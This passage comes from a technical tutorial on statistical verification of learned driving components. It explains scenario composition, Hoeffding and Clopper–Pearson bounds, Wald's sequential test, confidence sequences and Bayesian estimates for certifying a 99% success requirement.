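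The method works only for memoryless requirements, which one can check at each moment without knowing what came before. A rule that the estimate must never be wrong for nine frames in a row is not memoryless, because the car may enter the intersection just after five wrong estimates in a row.

Pomalapally and colleagues later extended the idea to requirements that depend on earlier steps of a run. They turn the requirement into an automaton, a small machine that reads the run step by step and stores only what it needs to decide whether the requirement is met. For the nine-frame rule, its state would be the current number of consecutive bad frames, and the ninth would put it in a permanent failure state.

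They simulate each type of road separately and call each one a primitive scenario. From the runs on the first piece, they calculate the probability μ(q) that the automaton ends in state q. They then replay the recorded runs of the second piece through the automaton from each such state. This takes no new simulation, because the automaton doesn't affect the car. The probability of being in state q′ after the second piece is

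μ′(q′) = Σ_q μ(q) · P(q → q′)

where P(q → q′) is the weighted fraction of second-piece runs that take the automaton from q to q′. They repeat this for each further piece and add up the probabilities of the states that count as passing. If the route picks its next piece at random, they average over the options, and if the order is random, they average over the possible orders.

The weights are necessary because the separate intersection runs don't start in the states that cars are in when they leave a straight. If cars leave the straight at 20 metres per second twice as often as the intersection runs start at that speed, those runs should count double. The calculation is the same as for day and night, except that here the two probabilities are unknown. Pomalapally and colleagues estimate both with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every observed state and adds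 the curves together.

The calculation also assumes that the controller reacts only to the current state. If a distance estimator smooths its output over several pictures, the state would have to include the estimator's memory of earlier pictures.

To test the method, they compared its estimates with the results of 1,000 complete drives by their neural controller on each of seven routes. The four requirements concerned near-stops, slow driving, a fast-slow-fast speed pattern, and sustained steering, which gave 28 pairs of route and requirement. The method used 1,000 runs of each primitive scenario (straight, intersection, roundabout and curve) and reused them for every route. The table shows four of the 28 results.

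| Route | Requirement | Complete drives | Assembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve, intersection, straight, intersection, curve | Never slow for more than three steps | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| Straight, then one random piece | At most one near-stop | 97.7% | 95.1% |
| Straight, intersection, straight | Sustained steering at some point | 62.8% | 54.8% |
| Straight, then three pieces in random order | Sustained steering at some point | 31.0% | 42.6% |

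The average difference over all 28 pairs was 0.039, and 20 pairs agreed to within 0.05. The largest difference, 0.116, is in the last row of the table. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between the states where one piece ended and those where the next started. They had already varied the starting speeds, headings and road shapes to increase the overlap.

They also gave both methods 15 minutes of simulation. The new method produced 14.6 times as many runs on average, and its estimates were closer to their 1,000-run values, with a mean deviation of 0.029 compared with 0.039. But those values were each method's own earlier estimates, so the deviations measure how fast the estimates settle, not whether they are right. When they divided the 15 minutes among the four primitive scenarios, the two methods tied. The new method's advantage therefore comes from using the same runs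 for many routes.

### Whether the guarantee survives

Pomalapally and colleagues can choose the number of complete drives to run with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded results is likely to be from its true value, for any number of runs. With 1,000 runs, the error is at most 0.043 at 95% confidence, so sampling error in the complete drives is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.116.

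No comparable bound covers the assembled estimates. Kernel density estimation is only "asymptotically valid", meaning that its error vanishes as the number of runs grows without limit. With 1,000 runs, an error of unknown size affects every weight and carries over from one piece of road to the next. Hoeffding's inequality also needs bounded results, but a weight can be very large if few intersection runs start in a state that the straight often produces. If no runs start there, the method misses that part of the distribution, and more runs from the same starting distribution won't cover it.

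If both densities were known and no weight exceeded M, the inequality would still apply to a weighted average, with an error up to M times as large. The day and night example meets these conditions with M = 3, because the engineer chose the test mix and took the deployment mix as given. The 2023 method avoids estimating densities by starting each piece from saved states, but it needs new simulations whenever a different road comes before that piece.

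The remaining error matters most for good components. In the table's second row, the failure rate is 2.3% from complete drives and 4.9% from the assembled estimate. This 2.6-point error is larger than the distance estimator's 1% allowance. The engineer could use assembled estimates during development to find the routes that most need attention, but she would need complete drives to support the 99% claim.

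## How many runs a fixed-size test needs

The engineer wants to show with 99% confidence that the distance estimator satisfies its contract in at least 99% of runs. Two standard calculations, both correct, give 105,967 runs and 459 runs. With 105,967 runs, the engineer can measure any satisfaction probability to within half a percentage point. With 459, the engineer can claim only that the probability is at least 99%, and only if no run fails. At 10 seconds of simulated driving per run, the larger test takes 294 hours and the smaller one takes 77 minutes.

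### An error bound for any component

Let p̂ be the observed pass rate in n runs. The engineer wants p̂ to lie within ε of the true probability p, with confidence 1 − δ. The statistician Okamoto proved in 1959 that, for independent runs,

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

Hoeffding later extended the result from coin tosses to averages of any bounded quantity, so it is also called the Hoeffding or Chernoff–Hoeffding bound.

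To prove the bound, let S be the number of runs that pass. For any s > 0, p̂ exceeds p by ε or more exactly when e^(s(S − np)) is at least e^(snε). Because e^(s(S − np)) is non-negative, Markov's inequality says the probability of this is at most its mean divided by e^(snε). The runs are independent, so the mean is a product of n factors, one per run, and each factor is at most e^(s²/8) whatever the value of p. The probability is therefore at most e^(ns²/8 − snε), which is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²).

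The same bound holds for an estimate that is too low, so the total probability of an error of ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this to at most δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.01, the test needs 5.298/0.00005 runs, or 105,967 after rounding up. Halving ε quadruples the number of runs, but raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases it by only 44%.

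The formula assumes independent runs, one fixed distribution and a number of runs chosen in advance. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested control policies trained by reinforcement learning. To keep the runs independent, they drew the starting state and all the noise afresh for every run and reset the simulator so that nothing carried over. To keep the distribution fixed, the engineer must not edit the network or the scenario program partway through. She also can't stop early because the pass rate looks good, although sequential tests do allow early stopping.

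Okamoto's bound ignores the observed success rate, which can make its intervals wider than necessary. David, Larsen and colleagues used the bound when they extended the model checker UPPAAL in *Stochastic Semantics and Statistical Model Checking for Networks of Priced Timed Automata* (2011). In one example, they estimated the probability that each of two trains would cross a bridge in time. Their 95% intervals were 0.541 to 0.641 for one train and 0.944 to 1 for the other. Both intervals are the estimate plus or minus 0.05, with the second cut off at 1. The formula gives 738 runs for this precision. If 734 of 738 runs succeed, a method that uses the observed rate can give a narrower interval, 0.986 to 0.999.

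### The Clopper–Pearson interval

That method is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which two statisticians published in 1934. It works with the binomial distribution itself instead of a bound on it. Suppose f of n runs fail. For any candidate value of p, the probability of seeing at most f failures is

Σ_{j=0}^{f} C(n, j) (1 − p)^j p^(n−j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j runs fail. If p is low, this probability is tiny, because such a component would normally fail more often. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p at which the probability equals δ, and the engineer rules out everything below it. The bound ends up above the true p only if the number of failures is so low that it had at most a probability of δ. This holds for every p and every n, so the method is sound.

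The two-sided interval uses the same method at each end, with δ/2 in place of δ. Statistical software can compute the one-sided lower bound as 1 minus the (1 − δ)-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters f + 1 and n − f.

Textbooks often call the Clopper–Pearson method "exact", but Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, point out that the name is slightly misleading. The method's coverage, which is the proportion of repeated uses in which its interval contains the true p, is often higher than the stated confidence level. This is because the number of failures is a whole number, so the probability that the interval misses p can rarely equal δ exactly.

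The Clopper–Pearson interval needs far fewer runs than Okamoto's bound. For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, Budde and colleagues calculate that Okamoto's bound requires 18,445 runs and Clopper–Pearson at most 9,701. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that the Clopper–Pearson interval is widest when exactly half of the runs pass, so an engineer can calculate a sufficient number of runs before seeing any results. If nearly all the runs pass, the same number gives a much narrower interval.

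When no run fails, the two-sided interval extends to 1, so the data can't show that failures occur. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the equivalent problem for harmful outputs, where if a sample contains none, the lower bound on their probability is zero.

### Allowing no failures, or a few

If no run fails, the sum above reduces to pⁿ. To show that p is at least θ, the engineer needs θⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln θ is negative, gives

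n ≥ ln δ / ln θ

For θ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the result is 458.2, so 459 failure-free runs are enough.

Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic, which they call Wilks' formula. They run a reactor simulation with random inputs and take the highest result as an upper estimate of, say, the 95th percentile. With 59 runs, the probability that all the results fall below that percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools* attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation. However, the method can greatly overestimate the percentile. When Hallee and Metzroth (2017) tried it on a distribution with a known 95th percentile, the estimate from 59 runs was 41% too high. Using the third-highest of 124 results reduced the excess to 24%.

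Allowing a few failures helps a contract test in a similar way. Solving the full sum gives 662 runs for one allowed failure and 838 for two. A component that fails in 1% of runs has at most a 1% chance of passing any one of the three tests, but a better component's chance depends on the test. The table shows how likely each test is to pass a component with a given true failure rate. The middle rate is that of the distance estimator when 10% of its driving is at night.

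| Test | Fails in 0.1% of runs | Fails in 0.58% of runs | Fails in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 459 runs, no failures | 63% | 7% | 1% |
| 662 runs, at most one | 86% | 10% | 1% |
| 838 runs, at most two | 95% | 14% | 1% |
| 6,100 runs, at most 43 | nearly 100% | about 90% | 1% |

The distance estimator meets its 99% requirement, but it would fail the shortest test, at 459 runs, 93% of the time. The engineer needs about 6,100 runs to give it a good chance of passing. The 459-run test makes sense only if she expects the true failure rate to be far below the limit.

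GS and colleagues found the same pattern for a failure-rate limit of 5% and 90% confidence. They needed 45 runs if none failed, 77 if one failed and 2,275 if 100 failed. In the last case the observed failure rate was 4.4%, which shows that a component close to the limit needs many more runs to be accepted.

### Fixing the allowed failures beforehand

Extending a fixed-size test after a failure lowers its confidence level. Suppose the engineer plans 459 runs and one fails. She adds 203 more, planning to claim the 662-run result if they all pass, and continues to 838 if there is a second failure. A component that fails in 1% of runs has at most a 1% chance of passing each test on its own, but with three chances its total probability of passing is about 2%. The confidence level is therefore about 98%, and it falls with every further extension.

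A confidence level describes the whole procedure, including what the engineer would have done with other results. An engineer who had planned 662 runs with one allowed failure could have accepted the same data, but she would also have had to complete all 662 runs when the first 459 were clean, and some tests that began that way would then have failed.

GS and colleagues suggest adding runs adaptively as long as certification still looks feasible. Without a correction, that would invalidate the fixed-size bounds they use. After one failure in 459 planned runs, the engineer can report the Clopper–Pearson bound for that result, which is 98.6%. This bound is valid but below her requirement.

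### Why a one-sided test near 1 is cheaper

Dropping one side of the interval explains little of the gap between 105,967 and 459 runs. A one-sided version of Okamoto's bound, which replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ), still needs 92,104 runs.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the variance of a single run's result. This variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a run passes, so it is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. Okamoto's formula has to work for both, so it can't use the lower variance to reduce the number of runs. With Clopper–Pearson, a two-sided estimate to within 0.005 at 99% confidence takes about 66,500 runs if half of them pass, but fewer than 3,000 if 99% do.

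The rest of the saving comes from establishing less about p. A failure-free test only rules out values below 0.99, which is easy for a component that almost never fails. It doesn't determine whether p is 0.995 or 0.9999.

The choice of method still matters when the engineer can do many runs. If she completes all 105,967 and uses Okamoto's two-sided bound, she can claim p ≥ 0.99 only if the observed pass rate is at least 0.995, which means at most 529 failures. With the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, she can make the same claim with up to about 980 failures.

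### Intervals that are wrong too often

The textbook alternative is the Wald interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It approximates the distribution of the observed pass rate with a bell curve. The approximation is poor near p = 1 because the number of failures is small and can't go below zero.

If all the runs pass, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the Wald interval shrinks to the single value 1. An engineer who trusted it would conclude after a few passing runs that the component never fails. If the true p is 0.99, a test of 100 runs has no failures 37% of the time, so the nominal 95% interval misses the true value at least that often.

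The Wilson score interval is a better approximation, but it is also unsound. If a component with a true failure rate of 0.17% is run 100 times, there is a 16% chance of at least one failure. The 95% Wilson interval for one failure starts at 0.177%, above the true rate, and it starts even higher for more failures. The interval therefore misses the true rate in 16% of such tests. This error makes the component look slightly worse than it is, whereas the Wald interval made it look perfect.

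Meggendorfer and colleagues explain that these methods, along with the Agresti–Coull, arcsine and logit intervals, either fall short of their stated coverage when there are few runs or achieve it only on average over all values of p between 0 and 1. High coverage at some values of p can offset low coverage at others, so the average is little help to an engineer whose component has one particular p.

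A continuity correction, which widens the Wilson interval to allow for whole-number counts, nearly solves the problem. Meggendorfer and two colleagues listed the corrected version as sound in 2024, but all three later joined Budde and others in classing it as unsound. Its coverage can fall short when the confidence level is high and p is near 0 or 1, as is usually the case in safety tests.

Budde and colleagues also checked whether unsound methods cause errors on realistic models. They estimated average costs or rewards rather than pass probabilities, using 44 benchmark cases and repeating each 1,000-run estimate 5,000 times. The normal-approximation interval's coverage was significantly below the stated 95% in 10 cases. Another common procedure keeps adding runs until the interval is narrow enough, and in one case its coverage was only 72%.

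### What the tools use by default

Many engineers will accept the interval their software reports. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of 11 statistical model checkers, using the tools' papers and, in some cases, current versions or documentation. Of the eight tools that could estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method. Three used Okamoto's bound, and COSMOS and UPPAAL used Clopper–Pearson. PRISM, one of the best-known tools, used an interval based on Student's t-distribution, which is unsound for this purpose.

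The results were worse when the user specified the error and left the number of runs to the tool. Only two of ten tools, Plasma Lab and SBIP, had a sound default, and both used Okamoto's bound. UPPAAL recalculated the Clopper–Pearson interval after every run and stopped once it was narrow enough. This is unsound because the procedure tends to stop too early, even though each interval would be sound for a fixed number of runs.

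Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper–Pearson in both situations. If the user specifies the error, the tool should calculate the number of runs in advance from the worst case, p̂ = 0.5. A two-step version uses part of δ for a rough first estimate and then plans the remaining runs for the values of p that are still plausible. They advise against Okamoto's bound for probabilities because it requires more runs than necessary. Their tool, MODES, now uses Clopper–Pearson by default. For averages of other bounded quantities, they recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the whole distribution.

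### Planning the test and checking the arithmetic

The table gives the smallest sufficient number of runs for a one-sided Clopper–Pearson test.

| Required probability | Confidence | No failures allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 45 | 77 | 105 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 95% | 99% | 90 | 130 | 165 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99% | 99% | 459 | 662 | 838 |
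| 99.9% | 99% | 4,603 | 6,636 | 8,403 |

For a test that passes only if every run succeeds, the number of runs required at 99% confidence is about 4.6 divided by the allowed failure rate. At 95% confidence, it is about 3 divided by that rate. Making the allowed rate ten times smaller therefore requires about ten times as many runs, so very small failure probabilities call for other techniques.

Some mistakes are easy to recognise from the numbers. If Okamoto's formula gives 14,064 runs instead of 105,967, somebody has entered 0.99 for δ instead of 0.01. This is easy to do, since David and colleagues write "a confidence level of 0.05" where others would write 95%. A factor of four usually means that somebody has confused the error with the full width of the interval. Budde and colleagues use ε for half the width, whereas Meggendorfer and colleagues use it for the full width. A smaller error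 should always require more runs, and if it doesn't, an inequality may be reversed. Budde and colleagues report that two signs in their derivation are the wrong way round in the published conference version.

If the software reports a lower bound of 98.85% after 459 clean runs, it has probably calculated a two-sided interval, whose lower bound reaches 99% only after 528 clean runs. An interval of zero width suggests that the software used the Wald formula or a close relative, such as the interval based on Student's t-distribution. If the report lists fewer runs than the plan, the engineer should find out what happened to the others. If simulations crashed, the component may have been the cause, so the cautious choice is to count those runs as failures.

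The confidence level also needs adjusting when one report contains several verdicts. GS and colleagues tested each policy under nine combinations of noise and divided their 10% error allowance by nine, so that all nine bounds would hold together with 90% confidence. Without noise, one policy failed in 4.60% of 10,000 runs. Its adjusted upper bound was 5.10%, just over the 5% limit, so they rejected it for those conditions. If this had been the only test, the bound at 90% confidence would have been about 4.9%, and the policy would have passed.

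The policy passed when noise was added to its actions, failing in 4.35% of runs with a bound of 4.84%. The noise probably didn't make it safer, because the difference between 4.60% without noise and 4.35% with it is within the normal scatter of two samples of 10,000 runs. When the failure rate is this close to the limit, chance can decide whether the policy passes.

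## Sequential tests that stop when the evidence suffices

A sequential test checks after every run whether the evidence already supports a verdict, whereas a fixed-size test always takes the same number of runs. The standard sequential test is Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Younes and Simmons adapted for statistical model checking.

### Wald's test step by step

The engineer chooses one value on each side of her 99% requirement, say 0.995 for a good component and 0.985 for a bad one. The values in between form the indifference region, where she will tolerate either verdict. She also chooses α, the probability of rejecting a component with p = 0.995, and β, the probability of accepting one with p = 0.985. Here both are 0.01.

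After k passes and f failures, she computes how much more likely these results are for the good component than for the bad one:

Λ = (0.995^k × 0.005^f) / (0.985^k × 0.015^f)

The ratio Λ starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.995/0.985, or about 1.01, and each failure divides it by 3. She accepts the component when Λ reaches (1 − α)/β = 99, rejects it when Λ falls to α/(1 − β) = 1/99, and otherwise runs the component again.

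Logarithms turn this into addition. A pass adds 0.0101 and a failure subtracts 1.0986. The engineer accepts when the total reaches 4.595 and rejects when it reaches −4.595. If no run fails, the engineer accepts after 455 runs. Each failure adds about 110 runs, counting the failed run and the roughly 109 passes needed to offset it. Five failures within the first 93 runs lead to rejection.

The thresholds work because any sequence of results that ends in acceptance is at least 99 times as likely at p = 0.995 as at p = 0.985. The probability of acceptance at 0.985 is therefore at most 1/99, or 0.0101, slightly more than the intended 0.01. Legay and Viswanathan (2009), in *Simulation + Hypothesis Testing for Solving the Probabilistic Model Checking Problem*, give the general limits on the two error probabilities, α/(1 − β) and β/(1 − α), and note that the sum of the actual error probabilities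 never exceeds α + β. In practice both are often lower than intended, since the ratio usually overshoots the threshold on the last run. In their example with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, simulation gave error probabilities of 0.175 and 0.082.

### The expected number of runs

Wald also derived a formula for the average length of the test. Let μ(p) be the average change in ln Λ per run:

μ(p) = p ln(0.995/0.985) + (1 − p) ln(0.005/0.015)

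If the test takes N runs on average, ln Λ has changed by N × μ(p) on average when it stops. By then, ln Λ is close to one of the two thresholds. With L(p) as the probability of acceptance, this gives

E[N] ≈ (L(p) ln 99 − (1 − L(p)) ln 99) / μ(p)

For a component that fails in 0.5% of runs, L is 0.99 and μ is 0.00456, so the sequential test takes about 990 runs on average. For one that fails in 1.5% of runs, it takes about 690 on average. A fixed-size test with the same two error probabilities needs about 2,000 runs and allows 18 failures.

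No other test with the same error probabilities needs fewer runs on average at p = 0.995 or p = 0.985. Legay and Viswanathan point out that this optimality holds only at those two values. The average is higher for values of p between them, and a single test can take far more than 2,000 runs because it has no upper limit. A fixed-size test can also be shorter if the engineer expects no failures. She can rule out p ≤ 0.985 with 305 clean runs instead of the 455 that the sequential test needs, but that plan would reject a component with a 0.5% failure rate 78% of the time.

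Narrowing the indifference region increases the number of runs a test needs far more than lowering the error probabilities does. In Legay and Viswanathan's experiments, reducing both error probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁰ increased the number of runs from 335 to 1,467, while narrowing the region from 0.1 to 0.005 increased it from 55 to 1,056.

An engineer who shares the runs among many machines must count the results in a fixed order. Runs that crash may finish early, so counting results as they arrive could put failures first and lead the test to reject a good component. Legay and Viswanathan collect one result from each machine in turn.

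### What acceptance means

The test's error limits do not apply to a component whose true p lies inside the indifference region. The table uses Wald's approximations to show how the test behaves in that region.

| True failure rate | Chance of acceptance | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 990 |
| 0.58% | 97% | 1,180 |
| 0.91% | 50% | 1,900 |
| 1% | 31% | 1,750 |
| 1.34% | 3% | 910 |
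| 1.5% | 1% | 690 |

At a failure rate of 0.91%, the evidence from passes and failures cancels out on average, so the test runs longest and its verdict is no better than chance.

The 1% row matters more for the engineer's claim. She wants to show with 99% confidence that p is at least 0.99, but a component whose p is exactly 0.99 passes this test almost a third of the time. Acceptance shows with 99% confidence only that p is above 0.985. This result is easy to misread because the requirement of 0.99 lies in the middle of the region and appears in the test's name or settings.

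To support her original claim, the engineer can use 0.99 as the bad value and 0.995 as the good one. She then needs 913 runs if none fail, plus about 139 more for each failure. The distance estimator fails in 0.58% of runs, so the test takes about 4,100 runs on average and accepts the claim about 94% of the time. A fixed-size test needs about 6,100 runs for a 90% chance of accepting the same claim.

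Another option is to allow a third verdict. *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2014) describes a variant by Younes that runs two of Wald's tests on the same results. In the braking example, one test would compare 0.995 with 0.99 and the other 0.99 with 0.985. If both tests favour 0.99, the engineer reports that the result is undecided.

### Tests without an indifference region

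Reijsbergen and colleagues compared seven tests and found that each has a weakness when p is close to the threshold. Wald's test gives wrong verdicts too often. Tests based on a fixed-size confidence interval often give no verdict. The two remaining tests, named after Azuma and after Darling and Robbins, stay within their error limits and eventually reach a verdict unless p equals the threshold, but they can take a very large number of runs.

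The Azuma and Darling–Robbins tests both track the number of passes minus the number expected at the threshold. After N runs, chance variation in this difference is about √N, while a true gap between the pass probability p and the threshold makes the difference grow in proportion to N. If the boundary grows at a rate between these two, chance will rarely stop the test, but the difference will eventually cross the boundary whenever there is a true gap. The Azuma test's boundary grows like N^(3/4) and the Darling–Robbins boundary like √(N log N). The user supplies a guess of the gap, which affects the length of the test but not its error probability.

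Reijsbergen and colleagues ran each test 1,000 times on simulated coin tosses with a threshold of 0.5 and a 5% error limit. The results below use an indifference level, or a guess of the gap, of 0.1.

| Test | Correct at p = 0.6 | Average runs | Correct at p = 0.501 | Average runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 95% | 37 | 48% | 68 |
| Fixed-size interval | 95% | 258 | 6% (90% undecided) | 259 |
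| Azuma | 100% | 380 | No verdict within a minute | 240 million |
| Darling–Robbins | 100% | 1,170 | 100% | 27 million |

The Azuma test is sensitive to the guessed gap. When the guess matched the true gap of 0.001, the test needed 3.8 million runs and was always correct. Wald's test with an indifference level of 0.001 needed 312,000 runs and was correct 94% of the time.

The two slower tests do not suit the distance estimator. Its gap from the 99% threshold is 0.0042, and by the paper's formulas the Azuma test would need about 220,000 runs, even with a perfect guess and a 5% error limit. Like Okamoto's bound, the test does not use the low variance of results when p is close to 1.

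### Recomputing an ordinary interval after every run

Computing an ordinary 99% confidence interval after every run, and stopping as soon as it lies above the requirement, repeats at every run the mistake of extending a fixed-size test after a failure. Each check adds another chance of wrongly concluding that the requirement is met.

Researchers still commonly check whether their results are significant before deciding whether to collect more data. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to doing this. They trace warnings about the practice to the 1940s, when Feller found it in research on extrasensory perception.

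An engineer who uses the shortcut with unlimited runs is certain to eventually accept a component with p exactly at the limit. The width of an ordinary interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but by the law of the iterated logarithm, the error of the observed pass rate repeatedly reaches the order of √(ln ln n / n), which is larger for large n. Acceptance could take very long, since ln ln n is only 2.6 after a million runs, but the error probability rises above its stated level well before then.

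Stopping once the interval is narrow enough, wherever it lies, is a milder version of the same mistake. The Chow–Robbins scheme uses the Wald interval for this, and sequential Clopper–Pearson uses the Clopper–Pearson interval. Both intervals are narrower when the observed pass rate is closer to 0 or 1, so the procedure tends to stop when chance has made the pass rate too extreme. Budde and colleagues calculated the coverage of both schemes for a 90% confidence level and a permitted error of 0.05, and found it below 90% for some values of p. Chow and Robbins proved only that coverage approaches the stated level as the permitted error shrinks to zero.

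The shortfall can be small. In *Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking*, Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2017) ran sequential Clopper–Pearson 200 times at each of several true probabilities, with a stated confidence of 95%. The lowest success rate was 94%, which is too close to 95% to tell apart with 200 repetitions. The calculation by Budde and colleagues is stronger evidence that the method is unsound.

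Frey repaired sequential Clopper–Pearson by calculating in advance a stricter confidence level to use each time the results are checked. Budde and colleagues say this calculation becomes impractical at around 100 to 1,000 runs, and Jegourel and colleagues could not complete it for errors smaller than 0.1.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, that are all correct together with the stated probability. If Cₙ is the interval after n runs, the requirement is

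P(p lies in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

An ordinary confidence interval satisfies P(p lies in Cₙ) ≥ 1 − δ for each n separately. A confidence sequence meets a stronger requirement: with probability at least 1 − δ, p lies in Cₙ for all n simultaneously. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) proves that this is equivalent to correctness at every stopping time. An engineer using a confidence sequence may therefore stop for any reason, such as a good result or an exhausted budget, and may resume the test later.

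The simplest construction divides the permitted error δ among a series of looks at the data. For example, the share for look i could be proportional to 1/i², which gives about 61% of δ to the first look, 15% to the second and 7% to the third, with all the shares adding up to 100%. An ordinary confidence interval is then valid at each look if its confidence level is set by that look's share of δ.

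More efficient constructions resemble Wald's test. Ramdas and colleagues explain them as a betting game. For each candidate value q, a gambler starts with 1 euro and bets on the result of each run at odds that would be fair if q were the true probability. If q is correct, the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1 euro, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 1/δ euros is at most δ. The confidence sequence consists of the values of q for which the gambler has not yet reached 1/δ euros.

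The bets in Wald's test always follow the same alternative, such as 0.995, but in a confidence sequence they can follow a prediction based on the earlier runs. A simple choice is to predict a pass with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k passes in n runs. If all n runs pass, the gambler who bets against q has 1/((n + 1)qⁿ) euros. For q = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this reaches 100 euros after 1,161 runs.

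The engineer can thus claim p ≥ 0.99 after 1,161 runs without a failure, compared with 459 in a fixed-size test and 913 in Wald's test. At the distance estimator's failure rate of 0.58%, she would typically need about 10,000 runs. The method needs more runs because it lets her stop at any time and gives her an interval for p instead of a decision between two values chosen beforehand. Bets that concentrate on values of p near 1 would reduce the number of extra runs.

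Some methods with similar names give a weaker guarantee. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) discusses "asymptotic confidence sequences", which extend intervals based on the bell curve. The bell curve is a poor approximation for components that rarely fail, so the engineer should check that her software uses a version that is valid for any number of runs.

### An error in earlier work on decision processes

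Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found the optional-stopping error throughout a line of research. The tools they examined estimate the highest probability of reaching a goal in a Markov decision process, over all ways of making its choices. They simulate the process, compute confidence intervals for the probabilities of individual steps, and derive bounds on the answer. If the bounds are too wide, they simulate more and recalculate.

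Kueffner and colleagues list six papers that used the full permitted error at every repetition, making their correctness proofs invalid. A 2019 paper had divided the error among the repetitions, but its code had a bug in that step. Still, Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case in which the existing tools reliably gave wrong answers. Those tools used the Hoeffding bound, which is so conservative that it seems to have hidden the mistake.

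Kueffner and colleagues' method divides the permitted error among all the state–action pairs and then uses a confidence sequence for each. On average, it needed 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art, a corrected version of the 2019 method. However, that was a weak baseline. They also tested improved versions of the old procedure, with Clopper–Pearson intervals and better-spaced repetitions. They scored each method by how many times more samples it needed than the best method for each model. The best confidence sequence scored 1.3, the best improved version of the old procedure 5.9, and the 2019 method 50. The new approach therefore needed roughly four to five times fewer samples than a well-tuned version of the old one.

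These savings do not directly apply to the distance estimator. Its scenario program already assigns a probability to every choice, so the engineer has only one p to estimate.

### Early tests of neural-network controllers

*Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zarei, Wang and Pajic, 2020) was among the first papers to apply a sequential method to systems controlled by neural networks. Its algorithm is designed to avoid Wald's indifference region. It simulates a batch of runs from random starting states and notes whether the pass rate is above or below the threshold. It then uses the Clopper–Pearson calculation to find the probability of error in concluding that p lies on the same side. If this exceeds the chosen limit, the algorithm simulates another batch.

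They tried it on three simulated systems. In the first, a car had to build up enough momentum to climb a hill. In the second, a two-legged robot had to walk a certain distance without falling or straying sideways. Its controller had two layers of 400 neurons, which made it too large for the proof tools of the time. In the third, a magnet had to hover at a changing target height. For each requirement, they repeated the procedure 100 times and counted how many verdicts agreed with the majority.

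The tests were short, and the longest took under a minute. With a 1% error limit, the average number of runs ranged from about 4 to 160 for the car, 11 to 160 for the robot, and 4 to 330 for the magnet. Agreement with the majority result was at least 98% in all but one case, a magnet test with a 5% limit, where it was 92%. That lower figure could be due to chance in 100 repetitions. Agreement with the majority also does not show that the majority was right.

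Zarei and colleagues cite a theorem that the verdict is correct with at least the chosen probability whenever p differs from the threshold. By the later standard, the theorem is wrong, because the algorithm recomputes the error probability after every batch as if the sample size had been fixed in advance, and stops as soon as the result is within the limit. With a threshold of 0.9, an error limit of 5% and batches of one run, the algorithm rejects a component that fails two of its first three runs, three of its first eight or four of its first fourteen. A component whose true p is just above 0.9 already has about a 7.5% chance of meeting one of these conditions, and later checks increase that chance further.

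The error matters less when p is far from the threshold, because the evidence then quickly favors the correct verdict. Most of their experiments were probably like this, given how few runs they needed, so many of their verdicts are likely to be right. An engineer could obtain the intended guarantee by keeping their simulations, replacing the Clopper–Pearson calculation with a confidence sequence, and stopping when the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold.

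## Bayesian estimates and tests

Bayesian statistics can give the probability that this particular distance estimator meets its requirement, whereas a frequentist confidence level describes only how often a procedure is right. To obtain that probability, the engineer must first supply a prior, a distribution describing how plausible she finds each value of p before any run.

### Updating a belief about p

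The usual prior for p is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1). If a is much larger than b, the prior puts most of its probability near 1, and if both equal 1, it is uniform. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior density by the probability of the observed results, which for s passes and f failures is proportional to p^s(1 − p)^f. The posterior is therefore a beta distribution with parameters a + s and b + f. The posterior probability that p is at least θ is the area under this density from θ to 1.

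With a uniform prior and n runs that all pass, the posterior probability that p is below θ is θ^(n+1). For θ = 0.99, it drops below 1% after 458 runs, one fewer than the frequentist count of 459. The counts differ by one because a uniform prior always gives the Clopper–Pearson lower bound for the same data with one extra pass. With one allowed failure, the engineer needs 661 runs instead of 662.

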